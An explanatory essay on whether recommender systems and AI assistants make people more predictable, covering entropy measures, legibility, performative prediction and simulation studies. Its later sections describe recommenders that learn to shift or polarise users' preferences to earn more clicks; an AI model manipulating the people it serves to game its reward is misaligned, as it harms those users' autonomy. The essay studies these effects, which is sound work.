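# Do optimising AI systems make people more predictable? Evidence from social media feeds, education and law

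## What would it mean for people to become more predictable or more legible?

Some researchers argue that software which predicts and optimises human behaviour also changes the people who use it, making them simpler, more alike and easier to read. The argument has mostly been about social media feeds, but versions of it now exist for AI writing assistants, schools and courts.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a recent form of the argument. A feed trains on clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. It comes to show people whatever draws the most predictable reactions, and those reactions become the next round of training data.

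The phrase "simpler, more alike and easier to read" combines several different properties. Predictability is how well someone can guess a person's next choice from what they know about that person. Legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, is how easily an institution or a machine can record, classify and compare people. Homogenisation means people becoming more like one another, whether or not each becomes easier to predict.

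Predictability, legibility and similarity to others don't always occur together. A man who has eaten the same lunch for thirty years is predictable, even if few other people eat it. A passport makes its holder legible to a border guard but gives little hint of where she will go next. Teenagers who all pick up the same slang in one summer have become more alike, but their parents may find them no easier to predict.

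### What the software optimises

An optimising system is software that selects its outputs to raise a measured score. The kind most discussed in this debate is the recommender system, which chooses which items a person sees and in what order. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, use the term broadly to include chatbots and systems that suggest friends, products or driving routes.

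In a typical feed, a model estimates how likely a user is to click on, finish or share each candidate item, and the software ranks the items by a weighted mix of those estimates, with weights chosen by the company. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, point out that business priorities determine this "objective function". Social media companies maximise engagement so that people keep scrolling and seeing paid content, while Amazon cares more about purchases. Prediction is a means to these ends, since the company earns money from the click and earns nothing directly from correctly guessing that somebody will ignore an item.

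Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, in stages. In the first, the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next in an enormous quantity of text. This stage scores prediction, but the text already exists and there is no reader for the model to influence. In later stages, developers adjust the model so that its answers score better with human raters, with a second model that imitates such raters, or on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. None of these scores normally includes a term for how predictable the users are, so if users do become more predictable, it is a by-product of optimising for something else.

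### Variety, unpredictability and difference

Information theory has a measure that keeps these ideas apart. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a choice X whose options have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) apply entropy to web browsing in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*. Entropy is zero for a user who only ever visits one site and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, for a user who spreads visits evenly over N sites.

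Now let X be the genre of film that somebody picks tonight, and let P be the person picking. The entropy of X splits exactly into two parts:

H(X) = H(X|P) + I(X;P).

The left-hand side is population variety, the uncertainty about a choice when we don't know who is choosing. H(X|P) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know who is choosing, so it measures unpredictability within a person. The mutual information, I(X;P), is how much knowing the person reduces the uncertainty. It measures difference between people, because knowing the person only helps if people's habits differ.

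Suppose ten people choose among ten genres, and each person always picks the same genre, which no one else picks. A stranger who doesn't know who is choosing faces ten equally likely answers, or log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty. Knowing who is choosing reduces this to zero, so all 3.32 bits come from differences between people. If everyone instead picks at random from the ten genres, the stranger still faces 3.32 bits, but knowing who is choosing doesn't help, so all the uncertainty comes from unpredictability within each person. If all ten people share one genre and always pick it, every term is zero. The table also includes a case in which everyone tosses a coin between the same two popular genres.

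| Ten people, ten genres | Population variety H(X) | Unpredictability within a person H(X\|P) | Difference between people I(X;P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each always picks a different genre | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Everyone picks at random | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Everyone always picks the same genre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a coin between the same two genres | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row matters most for this debate because its ten people are fully predictable, yet no two are alike. A high prediction score is therefore not, on its own, evidence that people are alike. A critic who argues that a feed is making everyone the same because it predicts what people want needs further evidence.

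Conversely, if the people in the first row become like those in the last, each becomes harder to predict (from 0 bits to 1) while the population loses most of its variety (from 3.32 bits to 1). *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of divergence among simulated online shoppers, using a different measure, based on inequality in purchases. Individual diversity (the variety within one person's choices) rose while aggregate diversity (the variety across the whole population's choices) fell. Ecologists make a similar distinction when they ask whether a species with a broad diet consists of animals that each eat everything or of specialists that each eat something different.

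Whether the random choosers in the second row count as homogeneous depends partly on the definition. They have identical habits, so the difference between them is zero, yet on any given evening they are watching all sorts of things. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) make the split with variances instead of bits. They place films on a numerical scale of genre, then measure how far users' averages differ from one another and how widely each user ranges. They treat homogenisation as strong when the averages are close together and each user's range is narrow, so the random choosers would not count as strongly homogenised.

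They define the "filter bubble" effect, in which people with different tastes each see only what matches their taste, as the first quantity divided by the second. The loyalists in the first row are the extreme case, since their second quantity is zero. By these definitions, a population with extreme filter bubbles will usually have little homogenisation, and vice versa, although people often list the two together as harms of recommendation.

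"What is known about a person" can include what they just did, as well as who they are. Kulshrestha and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps alternating between email and Facebook. Someone who knows only how often the user visits each site can guess the next one about half the time, while someone who also knows which site came last can guess it nearly every time.

Measured predictability also depends on how a researcher divides up the record. In another of their illustrations, a log that notes the main site in every slice of time reads AAAAAAABBBBBBBBAC, and the rule "same as before" gets 13 of the 16 steps right. If the log of the same browsing shows only moves between sites, it reads ABAC, and the rule is always wrong. A percentage such as the 85% average predictability that Kulshrestha and colleagues report for German web users therefore means little unless we know what was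 being predicted.

### Scott's account of legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott writes that premodern states knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land, harvests or even identity. Officials dealt with this by forcing complicated local practices into a standard grid that a central office could record and monitor.

His model case is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which Scott describes again in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. The crown wanted to know how much revenue its forests would yield each year. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class using the geometry of cones, counted the trees on sample plots, and combined the counts with assumed growth rates to plan the felling. They left out everything that brought in no revenue, including the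 fodder, medicinal bark, fruit and kindling that local people relied on.

After simplifying their description of the forest, the foresters changed the forest to match it. They replaced it with stands of a single species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all the same age and planted in straight rows, because these were easier to count, manage and sell. This worked for nearly a century. Later the soil became depleted, growth declined, and storms and disease did far more damage than they had in the old mixed woodland.

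Scott thinks states do the same to societies. He argues that a map of taxable landholdings changes who holds what as well as describing it, because the law enforces the map's categories and people have to change their actual arrangements to fit. Writers on algorithms have borrowed this part of his argument, that states reordered society to match their own categories.

Legibility often brings uniformity, as it did in the forest, but it doesn't have to. Scott's other well-known example is the permanent surname. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants in 1427, only about a third of households in the city and about a tenth in the countryside declared a second name. States later imposed fixed family names on nearly everyone so that they could tax and conscript them. The purpose of a surname is to distinguish people who share a first name, so it makes them much easier to find in a register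 but is almost no help in predicting what they will do. In the terms of the entropy identity, legibility can rise while all three quantities stay the same.

Scott did not regard legibility as bad in itself. The records that serve a tax collector or a political police also make public-health measures and poor relief possible. He extended the argument to large firms, though for them simplification has to be profitable.

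Software now does much of the classifying. The essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* applies Scott's idea to Facebook's interest categories and Spotify's machine-made genres. It adds that the result is often legible only to another machine, not to the person nominally in charge. Farrell and Fourcade revise Scott's idea because machine learning can sort people into much narrower categories than older bureaucracies could, and can keep changing them.

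### Why a prediction score can rise

Suppose a company reports that its system predicts people's choices better than it did five years ago. The improvement might come from a better prediction method, more data, or a change in the people themselves. Only a change in the people supports the claim that optimising systems make people more predictable.

The arithmetic shows how the three fit together. Score a predictor by its average surprise: after each choice, take the probability that it had given to what actually happened, and count −log₂ of that probability in bits. Over many choices,

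average surprise = H(X|Z) + gap,

where Z is all the information the predictor has about the person, and the gap is the penalty for using the wrong probabilities. The gap is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect model.

Suppose a woman strictly alternates between comedies and horror films, and a crude predictor gives comedy a 90% chance every night. Its average surprise is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is real uncertainty and 0.74 is the gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. Engineers correct the probabilities to 50–50, and the surprise falls to 1 bit. Then the company starts to record what she watched the night before, and the surprise falls to zero. She now looks perfectly predictable, although her choices have not changed. If she had given up horror films instead, the uncertainty would have fallen to zero without that record, because her behaviour had changed.

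(More data can help in both places. Extra facts about a person enlarge Z, while extra examples for training usually narrow the gap.)

The standard test of a recommender cannot detect whether people themselves have become more predictable. Engineers take a stored record of clicks, hide part of it, and score the system on how well it predicts the hidden part. The recorded behaviour is fixed, so any improvement in the score must come from the model or the data. *Social Physics* (2026) similarly argues that optimising click probability on a static test set cannot show whether a system narrows political or cultural diversity, or changes people's identity over years.

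To isolate a change in people, a researcher has to apply the same method to the same kind and amount of information at two different dates. Kulshrestha and colleagues estimate the limit on how accurately any algorithm could predict, which helps because a better algorithm would not change that limit. The limit still depends on how detailed the record is.

People can also change even if the predictor does not improve. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which the supposed AI systems made no algorithmic predictions. Participants' belief in the prediction was enough to affect how they reasoned about their own future actions. The paper leaves to future work whether real systems with a proven record would have a stronger effect.

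### Compared with what?

Even if people really have become more predictable, a recommender may not be the cause. They may have settled into routines as they aged, or moved to a town with only one cinema. To attribute the change to a recommender, one has to say what people would have done without it, and "without it" can mean more than one thing.

Whether a recommender widens or narrows what people watch depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a woman watches five genres a month with a personalised feed. She would have watched three if she had searched the catalogue herself, two if she had used a plain list of the most popular titles, and seven if a good human editor had chosen for her. The feed has widened her viewing compared with searching for herself or using the popularity list, but narrowed it compared with the editor's choices. A headline that recommenders "reduce diversity" is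 therefore incomplete without the comparison, and studies that seem to contradict one another may have used different comparisons.

In simulations, the researcher has to design the alternative that the recommender is compared with. Barlacchi and colleagues let each simulated shopper take an item from the recommender's list with some fixed probability, and otherwise choose from a personal set of candidates. In that set, 40% of the items are popular with everybody, 40% are ones the shopper has often bought before, and 20% are unfamiliar items drawn at random. They defend this as more realistic than a pure popularity baseline and less arbitrary than random choice, which seems fair. But even a shopper who ignores every recommendation then leans towards bestsellers, so the recommender's simulated effect is in addition to that lean. Anwar and colleagues instead compare seven recommendation methods,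 four of them idealised baselines.

Experiments on real platforms have a different weakness, which is that their control groups are never properly isolated, as Pappalardo and colleagues note in their review of 144 articles on the effects of recommenders. If a feed turns a song into a hit, people without the feed will hear it from friends who have it. Both groups then shift in the same direction, so the measured difference between them understates the feed's effect. These controlled studies, which compare groups exposed to different recommendations, are still better evidence than observational ones, which analyse a population under a single recommendation principle and so struggle to establish causes.

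There may no longer be a comparison group of people whom language models haven't influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) observes that developers can keep a training set clean by holding on to old data or filtering out machine-written text, but that neither step makes the people who write new text independent of the models, which may already have shaped their habits. Researchers can still compare today's writing with writing from before chatbots were common, but the differences will also reflect everything else that has changed since then.

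## Why might an optimising system make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made an influential argument about this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The designers of a feed that maximises clicks expect it to find out what people like and show them more of it. Russell argues that the software can earn more clicks by changing what people like, so that their next click becomes easier to guess. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

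1. The system chooses items so as to maximise clicks.
2. Users who are more predictable yield more clicks.
3. What people see can change their preferences.
4. So the system changes people's preferences in ways that make them more predictable.

Russell adds that people with extreme views are easier to predict, but the argument works without that claim.

Russell describes this as something feeds already do, both in the book and in his BBC Reith Lectures, as quoted in the New Statesman. He was more careful in written evidence to the US Senate in July 2023. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he writes that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" this happens, and cites a 2022 paper on recommender systems that he wrote with Micah Carroll and others. He also complains that secrecy at social media companies has made large-scale experiments impossible.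 His *Written Statement* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI in December leaves the claim unqualified and lists this kind of manipulation among risks that researchers have "studied extensively". It also compares recommenders to King Midas, because they pursue exactly the objective they were given, which was the wrong one.

The argument needs a further premise, which is that something in the way companies train or select these systems finds and favours changes in people's preferences that bring in more clicks. Such a change might be possible without the system ever finding it, just as a chess player may not play a winning queen sacrifice because she hasn't seen it.

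Predictable users yield more clicks only in some cases. Suppose a reader will open exactly one article tonight, and her feed has room for only one. The best guess earns a click 10% of the time if she is equally likely to want any of ten topics, but every time if she reads only about football.

But a feed can also gain clicks by getting people to click more often on everything, which can make them less predictable. Uncertainty about whether somebody will click on an item is highest, at 1 bit, when the chance is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits when the chance is 10% or 90%. A feed that raises a user's click rate from 10% to 50% gets five times as many clicks, but whether the user will click on each item becomes harder to predict.

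### Learning and steering

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that altered the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Standard machine learning theory assumed that a model's predictions do not change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

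Their framework adds one new object, the distribution map. Let θ stand for a model's settings. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data (people's characteristics and choices) that results when a company deploys that model. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, we are back in ordinary machine learning. Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data from a distribution D. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

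PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Now let φ be the model already in use, so that D(φ) describes how people behave today. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term outside the bracket is the new model's error on people as they are now. A company reduces it by learning, which means fitting the model to those people better. The bracket is the change in error caused by the change in people, and reducing error this way is steering. The equation is true of any model by definition, so it isn't evidence for or against steering, but it is useful for separating the two effects.

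Suppose a user picks A 60% of the time and B otherwise. A model that always predicts A is wrong 40% of the time. If deploying it leads the user to pick A 80% of the time, perhaps because A now appears at the top of the screen, the error falls to 20%. The model still always predicts A, so the drop in error comes entirely from the change in the user's choices.

An engineer could also have reached a 20% error rate by learning more about the user, without changing her. Perhaps two-thirds of her visits are in the evening, when she picks A 80% of the time, and the rest are in the morning, when she picks B 80% of the time. She still picks A 60% of the time overall, but a model that predicts A in the evening and B in the morning is wrong only 20% of the time.

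| Model and response | Error on today's behaviour | Change due to steering | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts A; user doesn't change | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Always predicts A; user moves to 80% A | 40% | −20 points | 20% |
| Predicts by time of day; user doesn't change | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Always predicts A; user tires of A and drops to 50% | 40% | +10 points | 50% |

Someone who sees only a final error of 20% can't tell whether the user changed.

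The bracket measures only an effect, which may be an accident, even though "steering" suggests a plan. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a company to choose a model. In ex-ante optimisation, the company picks the model with the lowest error on historical data, and so ignores the bracket. In ex-post optimisation, it picks the model with the lowest error after deployment, for instance by running randomised experiments that give different versions to different users.

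If one of the versions happens to make its users easier to predict during the experiment, its score improves and the company keeps it, without any version having to plan this. That would supply the premise missing from Russell's argument, at least for changes that appear before the experiment ends. It applies most directly to a company that selects for accuracy, the objective that Hardt and colleagues analyse. They note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives too, but a company that selects for clicks will favour predictability only where more predictable users also click more, as with the football reader.

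An optimising system might change the behaviour of creators rather than viewers. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could make the popularity of videos easier to forecast by rewarding creators for consistency, but they do not test this.

### Why a model can look right on data it helped to create

Companies regularly retrain their models on recent data. Under performative prediction, each retrained model changes the behaviour that the next one learns from. The process can settle at what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best available for the data its own deployment produces. If D(θ*) is the distribution of that data, θ* is stable when it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ. Retraining on new data then gives the company the same model.

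In the example above, a model that always predicts A is stable, because A is the best guess once the user picks it 80% of the time. But suppose the company had launched with a model that always predicts B, and that putting B at the top led her to pick B 70% of the time. B would then be the best guess, so this model would also be stable, with an error of 30%. The other model would have had an error of only 20%, but the company couldn't learn this from its records, because they contain no evidence of how she behaves when A is at the top.

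Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after deployment of all possible models. It can differ from the stable model and is harder to find, because the company observes D(θ) only for models it has deployed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, divides most proposed algorithms into those for finding stable models and those for finding optimal ones. For credit scoring and bail decisions, where mistakes are very harmful, it advises against "black-box" retraining altogether.

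Repeated retraining can settle on a stable forecast, though it does not always do so. For example, a television service might forecast how many minutes a viewer will watch tonight and promote programmes to her based on that forecast. With no forecast she watches an average of 60 minutes, and each minute of forecast adds half a minute. A forecast of 60 therefore raises her average to 90. The company retrains the system and forecasts 90, which raises her average to 105. The next round gives 112.5, and the sequence approaches 120 minutes, where the forecast matches her average.

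Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that the model's error, as a function of its settings, is a bowl with curvature at least γ, that the slope of the bowl changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data, and that the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the settings. Retraining then converges to a single stable point whenever ε < γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the viewer's ε of one half gives a factor of one half. The gap to 120 accordingly goes from 60 to 30 to 15. If each minute of forecast added more than a minute of viewing, the forecasts would keep growing until she ran out of evening. (The theorem doesn't cover the choice between A and B, which has no smooth bowl, and so that example can have two stable points.)

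### Influence without predictability

The forecasts have doubled the television viewer's average viewing time, but she is not necessarily easier to predict. If her viewing still varies by about 20 minutes from night to night, as it did before the service launched, the best possible forecast is off by as much as it was at the start.

When a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. If an app shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. The forecast may influence behaviour as strongly as the recommendation does, but that influence makes the forecast wrong.

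Morgenstern thought that such reactions made accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Suppose the share of a road's capacity in use is 0.9 minus half the forecast share. A forecast of 0.2 produces a share of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.5, so both are wrong. A forecast of 0.6 produces 0.6, so it is correct. The app can therefore forecast correctly by accounting for drivers' reactions, without making any driver's habits more regular.

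People sometimes predict an outcome in order to prevent it. Wisconsin uses an early warning system to identify pupils who may drop out of high school. If the warnings lead teachers to help, some of those pupils will graduate, and the predictions about them will turn out false. A company or school that judged such a system only by its accuracy after deployment would count those graduations against it.

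### How much can a company steer?

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how far a company can move people at all. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every person u in a population U. F is the set of changes that the company could make, z(u) is the person's data as things stand, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the company made the change f. The distance between the two says how much the person would change. We average it over everyone and take the largest average that any available change could produce (strictly, the supremum).

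For example, a video platform might have three possible changes to its ranking, which would shift the time people spend on political videos by an average of 2, 5 and 12 minutes a day. Its performative power over political viewing is the largest of these shifts, 12 minutes, even if it never makes any of the changes. Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out, so a change that moved half the users up by 12 minutes and half down by 12 would also count as 12 minutes.

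Power limits what a company can gain from steering. Let θ_SL be the model that it gets by learning from historical data, and θ_PO the one that does best after deployment. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the data change. With no power, ordinary learning is already as good as anything else. They compare a company in this position to a price-taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. The reverse doesn't hold, because a company may have great power and gain nothing in accuracy from it. The television service, which could double somebody's viewing without making it easier to forecast, is a case in point.

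Hardt and colleagues study what raises and lowers this power using a model in which people change their own characteristics to get a better result from a classifier. A video-maker who would earn £500 if promoted, but could earn £400 on another site, will spend up to £100 on meeting the platform's criteria. A better alternative reduces what the platform can make her do, so a platform has the most power when it is a monopoly and people have no outside options. Personalisation also increases its power, because a single rule doesn't change the behaviour of people who already meet it or of those who can't, while a personal rule can push each person to her limit.

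Competition can reduce a firm's power over its users. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, the power of each falls to zero in equilibrium. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone immediately joins whichever firm offers the better deal. Real users often stick to one service out of habit, and Hardt and colleagues list this tendency, along with addiction, among the things that standard measures of market power miss.

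Even ideal competition would not remove the feedback. In another of their models, many firms with the same objective split the users at random. As the number of firms grows, each has less reason to steer users, because its own model barely affects how people behave. Yet people still respond to the predictions of all the firms together, and the market approaches a performatively stable point of the kind that a single firm could reach by retraining. If the firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly.

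There are some measurements, mostly from search engines. In data from Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), which Hardt and colleagues reanalyse, moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's average click rate. A later experiment, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, used a browser extension to rearrange search results and found that consistent down-ranking could distort traffic at the top position by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine this with assumed figures for a site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, and estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

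These effects are large, but they are only effects on what people click at the time. Someone who clicks the first result because it comes first may have the same tastes as before, and may return to her old choices if the order changes back. The results therefore support the claim that platforms can steer behaviour, which is weaker than Russell's premise that what people see can change their preferences.

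The basic mathematics also leaves out lasting changes of taste. It assumes that the data depend only on the model in use, so people would return to last year's behaviour if a company reinstalled last year's model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) relaxed this assumption, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further by letting behaviour depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Its example is a music service whose predictions shape its playlists, which influence what people listen to later.

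People may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a social network in which some users deliberately ignore recommendations at times to keep their preferences from drifting too far. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct effect on these users' opinions in the long run. This is a theoretical result about users who know they are being influenced and care about it, and it doesn't show how many people are like that.

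### From feeds to AI assistants

An assistant that plans meals, books travel and answers messages has to predict far more of a person's life than a feed that chooses among existing items. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, extends the argument to such assistants in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. People can't specify in advance what they want in every situation, so an assistant has to predict some of it. Its measured performance can improve because it models the person better or because the person's wants have become simpler.

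Ammann gives the example of someone who usually orders a burger and fries but occasionally wants to try something new. This person is hard to serve on those occasional evenings. An assistant could learn to recognise those evenings, but it could also score better if the person lost interest in unfamiliar dishes and ordered a burger and fries every time. Ammann stresses that this could be an unintended consequence of how such systems work. She calls changes of this kind illegitimate because the person has no meaningful part in directing them.

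More generally, Ammann argues that predictive optimisers push people's values towards simplification, homogenisation or polarisation. She cites studies of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. But those studies are evidence about homogenisation, which doesn't by itself make anyone easier to predict. An assistant would also benefit if the diner became happy to eat whatever it ordered. It would get just as few complaints as if her appetite had narrowed, but a friend would find her next meal harder to guess than before.

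In a comment on the post, Carroll objected that most recommenders optimise only the immediate response and so are not particularly aimed at making people predictable. Ammann largely accepted this, and replied that the pressure comes from performative prediction combined with the "economic logic" in which companies use it. In her view, a firm steers people towards predictable behaviour because it can make money from predictability, for example through advertising. She did not find this dependence on commercial use very reassuring, because she thinks it would be extremely hard to keep AI models out of such use.

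The concession makes the argument depend on how a company earns money. If restaurants pay the assistant's maker a commission on every order, a customer who always wants the same burger is a dependable source of income. If she instead pays a monthly subscription for the assistant, the company may lose her once she gets bored with burgers.

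## Do real recommender systems have that incentive?

Carroll's objection to Ammann is about how much of the future a recommender's objective counts. Suppose r₀ is the reward (a click, say) from the next recommendation, r₁ is the reward from the one after it, and so on. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

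where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A myopic system has a γ of 0, so only the next response counts. A long-horizon system has a γ close to 1. In his comment on Ammann's post, Carroll wrote that most recommenders are myopic.

The horizon can completely change what a recommender does. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulate readers who each get 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Their "strong left" reader begins by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever she gets an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own, up to a ceiling of 75%. (They took this effect, in simplified form, from studies in which seeing a lot of opposing content on social media made people more polarised.)

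A myopic recommender always shows this reader left-wing articles, because she has a 40% chance of clicking on one, compared with 10% for a right-wing article. Over 30 articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose that ten right-wing articles are enough to bring her to the ceiling. A recommender that shows those first gets about one click from them and 15 from the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 16. It has a reason to do this only if it is optimising for later clicks as well as the next one.

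Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five such readers, from strong left to strong right, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The recommender learned much the same strategy. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed the two left-wing readers left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then gained clicks by recommending articles that matched the views it had hardened. It exploited polarisation with every reader except the centrist, although its input was a record of recent clicks with no information about anyone's politics.

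Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their simulation, so the experiment is not evidence that real readers react this way. They also chose plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. Large platforms need versions that use neural networks, which lack that guarantee. The result is good evidence that the incentive can exist and that a strong enough learner will act on it, but a commercial system with millions of items and noisy data might never learn to exploit it.

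### Accidental and incentivised influence

In his comment, Carroll also distinguishes accidental influence, which is a side effect, from incentivised influence, which the objective rewards. He compares accidental influence to the arrival of television, which changed how people produce and consume information without anyone optimising for it. He classes most of the evidence on popularity bias, which Ammann had cited, as accidental influence.

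Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploiting influence by comparing two versions of a recommender, one trained in the ordinary way and the other in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what people like. If the two versions would ever recommend something different in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence. The myopic recommender in the example above passes this test, since it would show the strong-left reader left-wing articles in both worlds.

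A recommender can pass this test and still change people a lot. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed, so it cannot plan to change them. In the paper's model, however, tastes and items are points in the same space, and each recommendation moves the user's taste a little towards the recommended item. A parameter, a, controls how strongly the recommender favours the item that currently looks best. At a = 0 it recommends at random, and at very high values it almost always recommends that item.

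They prove that when a is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ measures the size of the table of item attributes, tastes have only one possible resting point, whatever they were at the start. At higher values there can be several, and the user's starting taste affects which one she reaches. In their simulation with three items, users with different starting tastes ended up at the same point when a was 7 and at different points when a was 8. The formula guarantees a single resting point only for values below 1 in this case, so it is very cautious. (They also claim that every resting point is stable, which can't be right. With two opposite items and a recommender that strongly favours the leader, a user exactly in the middle is at rest, but the slightest push will send her to one side.)

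In this model, a recommender that experiments a lot makes people alike, and one that keeps recommending the items it rates highest can divide them into camps. Neither outcome requires the software to take future rewards into account. Whenever the user's taste and the recommender's estimate of it stop changing, the estimate is exactly right, so the company would see a system that had learned its users well.

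### A simulation with both kinds of recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a myopic and a long-horizon recommender on the same simulated users. Russell co-wrote it, and it appears to be the paper he cited in his evidence to the Senate.

Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The probability of picking a given type of item is proportional to its share of the mix multiplied by e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently the user picks what she likes.

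After each choice, the user's taste can change. She expects future feeds to resemble the current one, but with even more of its most common items. She tends to develop tastes that such feeds would satisfy, though her current taste still has some influence. Carroll and colleagues adapted this from an economic model in which people choose their own preferences.

They also made β depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° on the circle and a peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose half the items on offer match a user's taste perfectly and half are at right angles to it. A user at 80° picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user at 270° does so 98% of the time. The uncertainty about which kind the user will pick falls from 0.84 bits at 80° to 0.13 bits at 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users whose tastes are near 270°, and those users are also easier to predict.

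The users started with tastes around 130°. Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders with the same software, setting γ to 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the other. For comparison, they estimated how tastes would have developed without a recommender, which they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally they would have observed people who knew the whole catalogue and could choose freely from it, but they approximated this with a recommender that offers items at random.

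With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards one of the two peaks. The long-horizon recommender drove them strongly towards the other peak and concentrated them there. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had picked by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender that was rewarded for all three scores, which penalised it for moving users away from the last two sets of tastes.

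| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but on balance its users chose things they would have disliked if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. The penalty largely fixed this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but any company would notice.

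This is the closest thing to a demonstration of Russell's argument, and it depends heavily on how Carroll and colleagues built their simulated users. They made predictable users more rewarding to show the incentive at work. They acknowledge that they picked a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. Their users also have to pick something at every step and can't scroll past everything.

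The random baseline is questionable too. In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, random recommendations also change people's tastes, drawing them all to the average of the catalogue. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the baseline doesn't account for what people want their own tastes to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, but a recommender that gradually changed his mind would be penalised for it.

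A stricter remedy is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. This removes the incentive to change her preferences, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who became interested in politics on her own would still see very little of it.

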